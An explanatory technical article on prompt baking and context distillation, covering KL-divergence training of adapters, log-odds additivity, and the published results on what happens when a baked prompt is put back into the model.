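# Prompt baking and what happens when the prompt is put back

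## Prompts, weights and KL divergence

Prompt baking trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it used to behave with one. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to answer every question sadly can put an instruction to that effect before each conversation, or can train the instruction's effect into the model and leave the instruction out. If the developer trains it in and later puts the instruction back, the instruction may add nothing, since the model already behaves as though it were there, or the answers may come out sadder than the instruction alone ever made them. Either outcome looks like evidence about whether a prompt and a trained change of weights work through the same internal parts of the model or different ones. The strength of this evidence depends on what a prompt and a change of weights each do inside the model, and on the scale used to measure their effects.

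### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets this out. If two models have the same next-token distribution after every possible beginning, they assign the same probability to every passage.

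The last step of the model's computation yields one raw score per token, the logit. A function with the name softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any probability. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

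The model passes text through a stack of layers to compute the logits. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and the model computes them afresh for every text. The weights are the numbers in the matrices used to compute the activations, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Most layers have a feed-forward block, which works on each token's position separately, and an attention block, which moves information between positions. An attention block is made up of heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as independent operations that each copy information from one token's vector to another's, and whose results are added together.

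A prompt affects a model's output through attention. Attention heads at later positions draw on the activations of the prompt's tokens, which changes the activations at those positions and therefore the logits. The weights do not change, so removing the prompt removes its effect. Fine-tuning is further training, which does change the weights. A program computes how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, a measure of error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The new weights then apply to every text the model processes.

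Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt does not have the same effect as showing it the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model shown the list gives a very high probability to 64 coming next, and then 65. A model fine-tuned on the list and started with no context does not begin with 64. Fine-tuning makes lists of this kind more probable in general, so the model will continue a count that someone else begins, but however long the training went on, the paper's models never learned that the first tokens should be 64 and 65. If C is the list and X is the text that comes next, a prompt yields P(X|C), the probability of X given C, while fine-tuning on C moves the unconditional P(X) towards text that resembles C. To train in the effect of a prompt, one therefore has to train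 on what the model does after the prompt.

Researchers often avoid altering all the weights at once. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r (the rank) much smaller than either. For an input x the layer's output becomes

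h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-two correction to it holds 49,152. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), which gave the method its name, trains a correction of this kind, usually called an adapter.

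The formula also hints at why the effect of putting a prompt back doesn't simply add to the adapter's effect. If a prompt changes the layer's input from x to x + δ, the output with the adapter in place is W₀x + W₀δ + BAx + BAδ. W₀δ is the prompt's contribution in the original layer, and BAx is the adapter's contribution without a prompt. BAδ appears only when both are present, and training on unprompted text doesn't directly constrain it. It may be negligible, or it may strengthen or cancel the other terms. Real models are more complicated than this single-layer sum because they also have non-linear steps between layers.

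### What "pathway" means

The pathway of a prompt or a weight change is the set of activations and components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) through which it alters the output. A related term in research on model internals is "circuit", which the glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour.

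The idea has a solid basis in arithmetic. Each component adds its output to a running total, so the logits are a sum with one term for each component. The logits can also be split by route through the model. For a toy model with two attention layers of one head each, Ferrando and colleagues give four terms: the token's own vector going straight to the output, the route through the first head alone, the route through the second alone, and the route through both in turn. Elhage and colleagues could examine such routes one at a time in very small models.

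This is much harder in a practical model. With 32 layers of one head each, the same expansion has more than four billion terms, and real layers have many heads. The attention weights, which set how much a head draws from each position, also depend on the activations, so a prompt can reroute information as well as add to it. Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward blocks out of most of their analysis and set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes each component's share depend on all the others. Pathways are therefore only an approximate description of a full-sized model, and two of them can partly overlap.

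The computation in a prompted model cannot overlap entirely with the computation in a baked model running without its prompt. A prompt acts through attention heads that attend to its tokens, and the baked model has no such tokens. Any overlap has to come later in the computation, where the adapter might produce the same activations that the prompt used to produce, or might reach similar logits in some other way.

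### KL divergence

Training needs a number for how far apart two next-token distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over every token x. It is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. The natural logarithm gives the result in units of nats.

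Take a made-up case. With the sad prompt in front of it, a model gives the next token "gloomy" a probability of 0.6. Without the prompt it gives 0.2. To keep the sums short, let there be only one alternative, "cheerful", which then has 0.4 with the prompt and 0.8 without. The divergence of the unprompted model from the prompted one is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.659 − 0.277 ≈ 0.38 nats

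As training raises the unprompted probability of "gloomy" to 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.08, and at 0.6 it reaches zero. If training overshoots to 0.8, the divergence climbs back to 0.10. A loss of this form therefore penalises going past the prompted behaviour as well as falling short of it. It does not reward a re-prompted model for going beyond 0.6, because it compares the trained model without its prompt to the original model with it, and does not measure how the trained model behaves with the prompt.

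KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about training data that a model generated under a hidden system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). With probability one over the model's random starting weights, two different prompts produce different next-token distributions. The divergence between them is therefore positive, and the loss is lowest at the prompt that generated the data. In principle, then, the training target is specific to one wording of the prompt.

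The order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4), about 0.33 nats. Bhargava and colleagues put the prompted model first, which heavily penalizes the trained model for giving a low probability to something the prompted model often produces. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a later, related method that puts the trained model first and measures the divergence on text that model wrote without the prompt. This heavily penalizes the trained model for writing things the prompted model would rarely have written.

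### Log-odds

Probabilities are an awkward scale for checking whether two influences add together, because they cannot exceed 1. The prompt in the example raises the probability of "gloomy" by 0.4, but a second influence of the same size cannot add another 0.4 to a token whose probability is already 0.9. Odds avoid this problem. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

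| "Gloomy" as the next token | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Odds | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | 0.41 |

The prompt multiplies the odds by 6, which adds ln 6, about 1.79, to the log-odds. This raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.86, or from 0.9 to 0.98. The last gain is small because the probability is already close to 1, even though the log-odds change by the same amount each time. With only two tokens to choose from, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits. Components contribute to logits by addition, so log-odds are the natural scale on which to look for additive effects.

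There is some direct evidence that influences on a model do add on this scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put yes-or-no questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, asking whether a given statement was something it would say. They varied two things. One was the number of worked examples in the prompt, up to 128, all answered in the manner of some persona, such as a narcissist. The other was the strength of a fixed vector that they added to the model's activations, a technique known as activation steering. The log-odds of the persona's answer fitted a plain sum,

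a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N the number of examples, b the starting log-odds and the remaining letters fitted constants. For steering strengths that they had left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. They account for the sum by supposing that examples and steering both act on one internal quantity, the model's degree of belief in a concept such as the persona.

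The sum held only within a range and failed for very large steering vectors. In some other models, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than single questions. Bigelow and colleagues trained no weights, so their result supports additivity for a prompt combined with activation steering. Extending it to a prompt combined with an adapter is reasoning by analogy.

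### From context distillation to prompt baking

The use of a KL loss to train in a prompt goes back to Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a prompt of some 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and wanted its effect without using up space in the context window. Their method, context distillation, fine-tunes a model to minimise D(p₀(X|C)‖p_θ(X)), where C is the fixed prompt, p₀ the original model, p_θ the model being trained, and X ordinary text from a large corpus. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests, though paid raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which they took as weak evidence that distillation was slightly worse. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step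 reasoning. They point out that, unlike in ordinary distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights and differ only in the text they see. On ten language tasks, distillation raised the score of a student without instructions from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, against 43.4 for the teacher that had them. They regarded the teacher's score as generally an upper bound. In September 2024 Bhargava and colleagues introduced the name prompt baking for training any prompt into a model's weights this way, and reported that on some tasks the baked model, when given its prompt again, did better than the original model with the same prompt.

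## How prompt baking trains a prompt into the weights

Prompt baking uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is the original model with the prompt in front of the input, and the student is that model without the prompt but with an adapter added. Training changes only the adapter. Bhargava and colleagues write the baked weights as θ_u = θ + Δθ, where θ is the original weights, u is the prompt and Δθ is the adapter.

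### The training loop

A program repeats five steps:

1. It picks a question. For instruction prompts, Bhargava and colleagues drew the questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, whatever the instruction was.
2. The teacher answers the question with the prompt in place, sampling one token at a time.
3. Both models process the finished answer. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the answer, and the student receives only the question and the answer. One pass through each model gives its full next-token distribution at every position in the answer.
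4. The program computes the KL divergence between the two distributions at each position, with the teacher's first, and adds up the results.
5. It adjusts the adapter slightly to lower this total and leaves the original weights alone.

The loop needs no answer key and no dataset written for the particular prompt. Some prompts took as little as five minutes to bake.

Suppose the prompt tells the model always to be sad and the question asks for the capital of France. The teacher answers "Paris, where it never stops raining". The student gets the question without the prompt, followed by the same answer one token at a time. The divergence on "Paris" is close to zero, because a model without the prompt would begin the same way. After "Paris", the teacher gives a high probability to a comma and a gloomy remark, while the student gives a high probability to a full stop. Most of the loss comes from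 this point on, so this part of the answer changes the adapter most.

Over a batch of N questions the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_t D( P_θ(· | u, x_n, y_n,<t) ‖ P_θu(· | x_n, y_n,<t) )

Here x_n is the nth question, y_n is the teacher's answer to it, and y_n,<t is the part of that answer before position t. The inner sum runs over positions from 1 to T, the length of the answer. P_θ is the next-token distribution under the original weights, and P_θu is the distribution under the baked weights. The dot stands for every token that could come next. The prompt u appears only on the teacher's side.

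This double sum estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. But the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities splits into one term per token. Averaging each term over answers written by the teacher gives the expected KL divergence at that position. Sampling N answers from the teacher, adding up the divergences in each, and taking the mean therefore gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the total. Answers from another source would give an estimate of a different quantity.

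### Why the full distribution matters

The program could instead fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, treating each sampled token as the only right one. In the earlier example with two possible words, the prompted model gives "gloomy" a probability of 0.6 and the unprompted model gives it 0.2. The slope of the KL loss with respect to the student's logit for a token is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For "gloomy" that is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training raises the logit. With fine-tuning on samples, the slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 when the teacher samples "gloomy" and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 when it samples "cheerful". The average over many samples is also −0.4, but each sample moves the logit too far or in the wrong direction. When the student reaches 0.6, the KL slope is zero, while individual samples keep moving the logit up or down.

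Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, make the same argument for a similar method that trains the contents of documents into a model. They add that these stray pushes can overwrite things the model already knew. With the KL loss, the student keeps its distribution wherever it already matches the teacher's. They also divide both models' logits by a number above 1 before the softmax, which gives unlikely tokens more weight in the loss, so the student learns which answers have low probability under the teacher as well as which have high probability.

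Bhargava and colleagues tested how much of the distribution the student needs. They baked in a prompt telling the model to repeat the user's words in reverse order, and varied how many of the most probable tokens they kept at each position. Keeping only the top token comes close to fine-tuning on a single right answer. At a given training set size, the baked model generalised only when they kept more than a threshold number of tokens. They suspect a larger training set would lower the threshold. The arithmetic above supports this, since more samples can make up for less information in each, but the published test covers only one prompt.

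### How closely baked models match the prompted model

Bhargava and colleagues call their model Llama 3 and don't give its size. They compare their score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with a published accuracy of 79.6%. Meta's model card lists 79.6% for the instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and 93.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. So the 2024 results very probably come from the 8B instruction-tuned model, which was small even then.

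Their main example is a prompt that makes the model always sad. They used standard language-processing software to score the negative sentiment of the model's answers without the prompt. As baking went on, this score rose smoothly from the original model's level to the prompted model's level, so stopping early gives an intermediate level of sadness. They call stopping early half-baking, and present it as a way to adjust a prompt's strength, which is hard to do by rewording the prompt.

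They also claim that a half-baked model is moderately sad in every answer, rather than neutral in some and very sad in others. Averaging the two models' probabilities would produce the second pattern. For example, if the unprompted model answers "blue" and the prompted one "red", an equal average gives each colour half the time. They take the difference as a sign that training moves the weights along a meaningful path. The smooth sentiment curve doesn't show which pattern occurs, because a mixture with a slowly growing share of very sad answers would also raise the score smoothly.

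To check the match more directly, they compared the log-likelihoods that the baked and prompted models assign to the same answers, using questions that were not in the training data. They report two different pairs of values for r², a measure of how well one set of numbers predicts another. In the text, r² rises from −16.24 before baking to 0.96 after it, while in the figure caption it rises from 0.69 to 0.98. They do not explain the discrepancy. The square of a correlation cannot be negative, so −16.24 must come from the other common definition, one minus the ratio of squared errors to variance, which also penalises a constant offset. The caption's figures may be squared correlations. Both pairs end close to 1, so the baked model tracks the prompted one closely, but the size of the improvement depends on which pair one uses.

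On prompts that give an instruction, baked models performed within 8% of the prompted model on held-out questions. Bhargava and colleagues also baked in sets of worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers often put before a test question to raise accuracy. The examples were for six benchmarks in maths word problems (GSM8K and ASDiv), short Python programs (MBPP), school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Averaged over three training runs, the baked models without the examples came within 1.4% of the original model's accuracy with them.

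On some benchmarks, coming within that margin is weaker evidence that baking worked. On ASDiv, the worked examples improve the original model's accuracy by only 0.2%, so a model that had learned nothing from baking would also have come within 1.4%.

The match was looser for facts. Bhargava and colleagues baked in two news items from August 2024, about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder, and wrote 20 questions about them.

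| Accuracy on the 20 questions | No news | Arrest only | Release only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked into the weights | 5% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Given as a prompt | 5% | 65% | 70% | 80% |

For the last column, they baked in one item and then the other, and the second did not erase the first. The baked model scored 10 to 12.5 points below the prompted one on single items and 2.5 points below it on both together. Each question is worth five points, so the gaps range from half a question to two and a half questions. The half questions must come from averaging or partial credit.

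In another test, a model with a typhoon report baked in advised a user in Japan to take an umbrella, even though the user's question didn't mention the storm. Half-baking worked less well for facts than for sadness. In early trials, models with half-baked facts sometimes made up related details. The order of baking also matters when facts contradict each other. Baking in that a candidate is staying in a race and then that he is leaving it gives a different model from baking them in the reverse order.

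Changing the weights can also damage other abilities. Bhargava and colleagues tested each of the six benchmark models on all six benchmarks, with the tested benchmark's own worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell by 3.4% at most. They had expected some loss, since each model now had a distracting prompt in its weights. To guard against such damage, Kujanpää and colleagues add a second KL term during training, which penalises the student for drifting from the original model's answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to the new material.

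### Letting the student write the text

In the 2024 method the teacher writes all the training text, so the student only practises continuing answers that begin as the prompted model would begin them. In use, the student has to continue its own text. If it opens with a cheerful remark that the sad teacher would never have made, its training hasn't shown it how to continue. This problem is called exposure bias, and training on text from another source is called off-policy. Kujanpää and colleagues partly address the problem by sampling the training answers with extra randomness. Some answers then contain odd tokens, and the student learns how to recover by matching the teacher's distribution at the next position.

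*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, from researchers at Microsoft, has the student write the answers. The teacher, with the prompt in its context, then computes its distribution at each position of the student's answer, and the loss is the average divergence between the two models' distributions over those positions. The student's distribution comes first in the divergence because the student wrote the text, just as the teacher's comes first in prompt baking. To save computation, the loss includes only the 256 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability at each position.

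The experiments compared this with an off-policy method that, like prompt baking, trained on the teacher's text with the teacher's distribution first. The teacher and student were the same model, with the teacher's weights frozen. For the medical and safety tasks, the prompt was a system prompt that an optimisation method had tuned for the task. For maths and two simple text games, it was a list of lessons that a model had written for itself after working through other problems. The researchers generated 300 such lists, and the results below use the one that scored highest on validation problems.

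| Accuracy (%) | Original, no prompt | Original, prompted | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
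| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy student did better than the off-policy one in eight of the nine settings, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. Some of these gaps are small for the size of the tests. Each game score comes from 128 games, so the on-policy student's lead on Sokoban is three games.

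*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for student-written text, but an inconsistent one. On six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.9 before training, 68.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 70.1 after one on-policy method and 68.2 after another. These results are weaker evidence about baking because the teacher sees the correct answer to each training question, or a correct example of using a tool, instead of a fixed prompt.

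Evidence on forgetting is mixed too. The Microsoft researchers tested their students on IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. Distilling lessons for Frozen Lake lowered the score from 67.3 to 65.4 with off-policy training and to 66.7 with on-policy training. But when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the medical task with the on-policy method in *When Context Returns*, its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially during training. On-policy training may cause less forgetting than off-policy training, but it doesn't prevent it.

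### Students that beat the prompted model

In all nine settings in the Microsoft table, both students beat the original model with its prompt, including the off-policy student, which was trained much as in prompt baking. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 view of Snell and colleagues that the teacher's score is generally an upper bound, but they don't contradict the mathematics. A student with exactly zero loss on every input would have the same distributions as its teacher, and therefore the same accuracy, apart from sampling luck. A student that truly beats its teacher must differ from it in ways that happen to help on the test.

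The Microsoft researchers attribute the gains on maths and games to the training problems. The list of lessons came from validation problems, and the student then trained on further problems that the original model had not used. For these problems, the student saw only the teacher's distributions, not the correct answers, so any extra information had to come from how the prompted model behaves on more examples.

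The way the researchers chose which version of the student to report may also explain the result. For the maths and game tasks, they saved the student every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. Selecting on the test itself inflates the student's score, and the prompted original had no similar selection.

Wang and colleagues used the same data splits, but averaged the last three saved versions of each on-policy student instead of picking the best one. The student and teacher were the same model in 12 of their settings. According to their tables, the unprompted student beat the prompted original in only two of these. The Llama-3.2-3B student scored 74.8 on the medical questions against the original's 73.2, and the Qwen3-4B student scored 51.8 on Sokoban against the original's 43.0. In the other ten settings, the student scored 0.3 to 12 points lower than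 the original. They trained each student only once, so the smallest of these differences could be chance.

Wang and colleagues optimised a separate system prompt for each model, and their prompted originals were much stronger than Microsoft's. On the medical questions, prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.2 in their experiments and 72.2 in Microsoft's, but the students scored almost the same, at 77.1 and 76.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger prompt went with a weaker student, 58.9 against 62.3. The two set-ups differ in other ways, and the unprompted originals don't score quite the same either. Still, the students' scores seem to depend less on the quality of the prompt than they would if the students were simply copying its effect. Part of their gain may come from practice on the task, whatever prompt the teacher had.

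Bhargava and colleagues found that in long conversations, a prompted model gradually loses the persona its prompt gave it, as the prompt's influence on later text fades. Their baked models kept the persona almost constant. An adapter changes the computation at every position, however long the conversation gets.

The prompted level is therefore a reference point that a baked model can exceed on some measures even before the prompt is put back, so a high score with the prompt back is not necessarily due to the prompt.

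### What the loss leaves free

The baking loss does not measure how the baked model behaves when the prompt is put back, and Wang and colleagues point out that the on-policy loss does not either.

Three baked models could each give "gloomy" a probability of exactly 0.6 without the prompt and still differ when the prompt is put back. In the first, the probability stays at 0.6. In the second, the prompt multiplies the odds by 6, as it did in the original model, and the probability rises to 0.9. In the third, the prompt and the adapter interfere, and the probability drops to 0.3. All three have zero loss at this position, so the training objective doesn't favor any of them.

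The outcome isn't arbitrary, because training starts from the original weights. At the first step the adapter is zero, so the student with the prompt would match the teacher perfectly. Every update then trains the student without the prompt, and any change to the prompted student is a side effect. In one model, Qwen3-4B trained on Sokoban, Wang and colleagues compared the update that ordinary on-policy distillation would make next with the update that would bring the model's answers with the prompt into line with its answers without it. The cosine similarity between the two updates was close to zero in most parts of the network, so distillation was moving the weights in directions almost unrelated to keeping the prompted answers the same as the unprompted ones.

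Controlling how the model behaves when the prompt is put back requires an extra loss term. Wang and colleagues tried adding a second divergence that compared the prompted student to the prompted teacher, so that the student had the same target with and without the prompt. On the medical questions, the prompted accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.2% before training to about 66% by the tenth step, then gradually recovered. They got better results by training the student's prompted answers to match its own unprompted answers, which were held fixed as the target. A developer who adds this term is choosing a model that ignores the prompt when it is put back. Bhargava and colleagues proposed something similar as future work in 2024, training a prompted model to behave like an unprompted one so that it would be less sensitive to harmful requests, but their baking loss contains no such term.

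## What happens when the prompt is put back

Re-prompting a baked model means giving it the same prompt that training baked into its weights. The baking loss does not measure how the model behaves with that prompt, so only an experiment can show what re-prompting does. A fair test compares the original and baked models, each with and without the prompt.

### Four conditions and five outcomes

In the running example, "gloomy" competes with "cheerful" to be the next token. If baking has worked perfectly, three of the four conditions look like this:

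| Probability of "gloomy" (log-odds in brackets) | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 (−1.39) | 0.6 (0.41) |
| Baked model | 0.6 (0.41) | to be measured |

The prompt adds 1.79 to the original model's log-odds, and baking also adds 1.79. If the two effects add up exactly, the re-prompted model will have log-odds of about 2.2, which is a probability of 0.9. The interaction is the amount by which the measured result differs from this sum. Writing L for the log-odds,

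interaction = L(baked, prompt) − L(baked, no prompt) − L(original, prompt) + L(original, no prompt)

There are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Level of the re-prompted model | Example | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | below the prompted original | 0.3 | −3.04 |
| Saturation | same as the prompted original | 0.6 | −1.79 |
| Partial addition | above the prompted original, below the sum | 0.8 | −0.81 |
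| Exact addition | equal to the sum | 0.9 | 0 |
| More than additive | above the sum | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The last three are all forms of amplification, since the behaviour goes beyond the level of the original prompted model.

Baked models rarely match the prompted level exactly, so the sum has to use the measured value in each condition. If baking had raised "gloomy" only to 0.5, exact addition would predict 0.86 with the prompt back. Overshooting the prompted level can be more misleading. If the baked model reaches 0.7 without the prompt and stays at 0.7 with it, the re-prompted model beats the prompted original even though the prompt contributed nothing. This is a realistic possibility, because some on-policy students have beaten their prompted originals before anyone put a prompt back. The prompt can be credited with amplification only if the re-prompted model beats both the prompted original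 and the baked model without its prompt.

Amplification can also make a model worse, because it takes the model further in whichever direction the prompt pushed it. Jin and colleagues put worked examples in front of programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, and their untrained model's score fell from 80.5 to 76.2 with one way of choosing the examples and to 73.8 with another. A model with the better set of examples baked in perfectly would also score 76.2. If the effects added exactly in log-odds, giving it the examples again would lower its score to about 71.

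In a long conversation, the result also depends on which turn is measured. A prompted persona fades over many turns, while a baked one stays nearly constant. A baked model with the prompt put back could match the prompted original in its first reply and show a much stronger persona by its tenth, only because the original's persona has faded.

### Why the scale matters

Adding log-odds can look like three different results on the probability scale, depending on how likely the behaviour is to begin with. Each row below assumes that baking reproduces the prompt's effect perfectly and that putting the prompt back adds the same log-odds again.

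| Original, no prompt | Original with prompt | Re-prompted | Gain from the prompt | Further gain from re-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.45 | 0.047 |

The prompt multiplies the odds by 11 in the top row, by 6 in the middle row and by 19 in the bottom row, and re-prompting multiplies them by the same factor again. Probabilities alone would suggest that the prompt and the adapter strongly reinforce each other in the top row, that their combined effect is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects in the middle row, and that the model has saturated in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the output has very little room left to change, whatever is happening inside the model.

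Log-odds solve this problem only if they can be estimated well when the probability is near 0 or 1, which is difficult with sampled answers. In the bottom row, a researcher who samples 100 answers from each model should expect about 95 sad answers from the prompted original and 99 or 100 from the re-prompted model. That difference could be due to chance, since if two identical models produced five cheerful answers between them, all five would come from the same model about 6% of the time. And if all 100 answers from a model are sad, its estimated log-odds are infinite. When the behaviour depends on a single token, as with a yes-or-no question, the researcher can avoid sampling by reading the probability directly from the model.

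Averaging probabilities over questions can also make the effect look saturated when it isn't. Suppose half the questions are about holidays and half are sums. On the holiday questions, the probability of a sad answer rises from 0.5 to 0.95 with the prompt, and to 0.997 when the prompt is put back into the baked model. On the sums it stays at 0.01 throughout. The averages are 0.255, 0.48 and 0.504. In log-odds, the prompt adds 0.99 to the average and re-prompting adds only 0.09, which looks like saturation even though the effects add exactly on every question where the prompt has any effect. Calculating the log-odds for each question before averaging prevents this error.

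The result also depends on which words are counted. With a third word in the running example, "gloomy" might have a probability of 0.2, "grey" 0.2 and "cheerful" 0.6. If the prompt multiplies the odds of each sad word against "cheerful" by 6, the probability of "gloomy" rises to 0.4. If baking also multiplies these odds by 6, and the prompt does so again when it is put back, the probability of "gloomy" rises only to 0.48, because the two sad words now split nearly all the probability between them. The combined probability of the sad words rises from 0.4 to 0.8 to 0.96, and their combined odds rise sixfold each time.

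### Do separate influences add?

Exact addition is a useful reference point only if separate influences on a model sometimes add in log-odds. The best evidence that they do comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who fitted such a sum to the effects of worked examples and activation steering.

Their experiment is a larger version of the four-condition design. They used five personas, defined by psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The persona's answer was "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so a model could not appear to adopt the persona by always agreeing. To build each steering vector, they averaged the model's activations over two contrasting sets of text and subtracted one average from the other. They then added multiples of the vector at a single layer. They tested 25 different example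 counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

Their formula makes a prediction that one can check. The model is equally likely to give the persona's answer or the opposite one when the log-odds are zero. Setting the sum a·m + b + γN^(1−α) to zero and solving for the number of examples gives the crossover point:

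N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Here m is the steering strength and b is the starting log-odds. Modest steering can greatly reduce the number of examples the model needs to reach the crossover. With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering, 9 if steering adds 1 to the log-odds, and 4 if it adds 2.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it on some steering strengths and predicted the crossover points at others. The predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already shows by default, such as openness. It was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the examples taught the model to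 swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

The effect of steering followed the formula's sum only for strengths between −3 and 3 on the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 0.5, even with a long list of examples in the prompt. Two pushes in the same direction can therefore weaken the behaviour if together they are too strong, which would look like interference in a re-prompting test. A correlation of 0.97 also leaves room for a small interaction. The experiments used only one method of building steering vectors and did not train any weights.

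The formula also suggests that the effects of two copies of the same prompt may not add exactly. Because the number of examples enters as N^(1−α), doubling the examples less than doubles their contribution to the log-odds. Suppose that baking a list of examples has the same effect as having them in the context, so that re-prompting doubles the number of examples. With α = 0.5, the total contribution would be 1.41 times the original. In the running example, the probability of "gloomy" would then rise to 0.76, instead of the 0.9 that full addition would give. By this account, partial addition would be an ordinary result for a prompt made of examples.

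### What the 2024 experiments found

For each of the six benchmarks whose worked examples they had baked in, Bhargava and colleagues re-prompted the baked model with the same examples. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model given those examples, and averaged the results over three training runs.

The clearest gain was on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The re-prompted model scored 81.0%, 1.4 points above Meta's published 79.6%. Bhargava and colleagues say they used the same worked examples and set-up as Meta. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gain is about 18 problems. A score of about 80% on a test this size has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the result is suggestive but could be partly luck. Averaging over training runs reduces chance variation from training, but not from the choice of test problems, because every run is scored on the same problems.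 The gain also includes any small difference between the two evaluations.

The re-prompted model scored 80.2% on ASDiv, 0.7 points above the prompted original. Bhargava and colleagues play this result down. Their chart scales each benchmark to the gap between the original model's accuracy with and without the examples. On ASDiv that gap is only 0.2 points, so a 0.7-point gain goes off the top of the chart.

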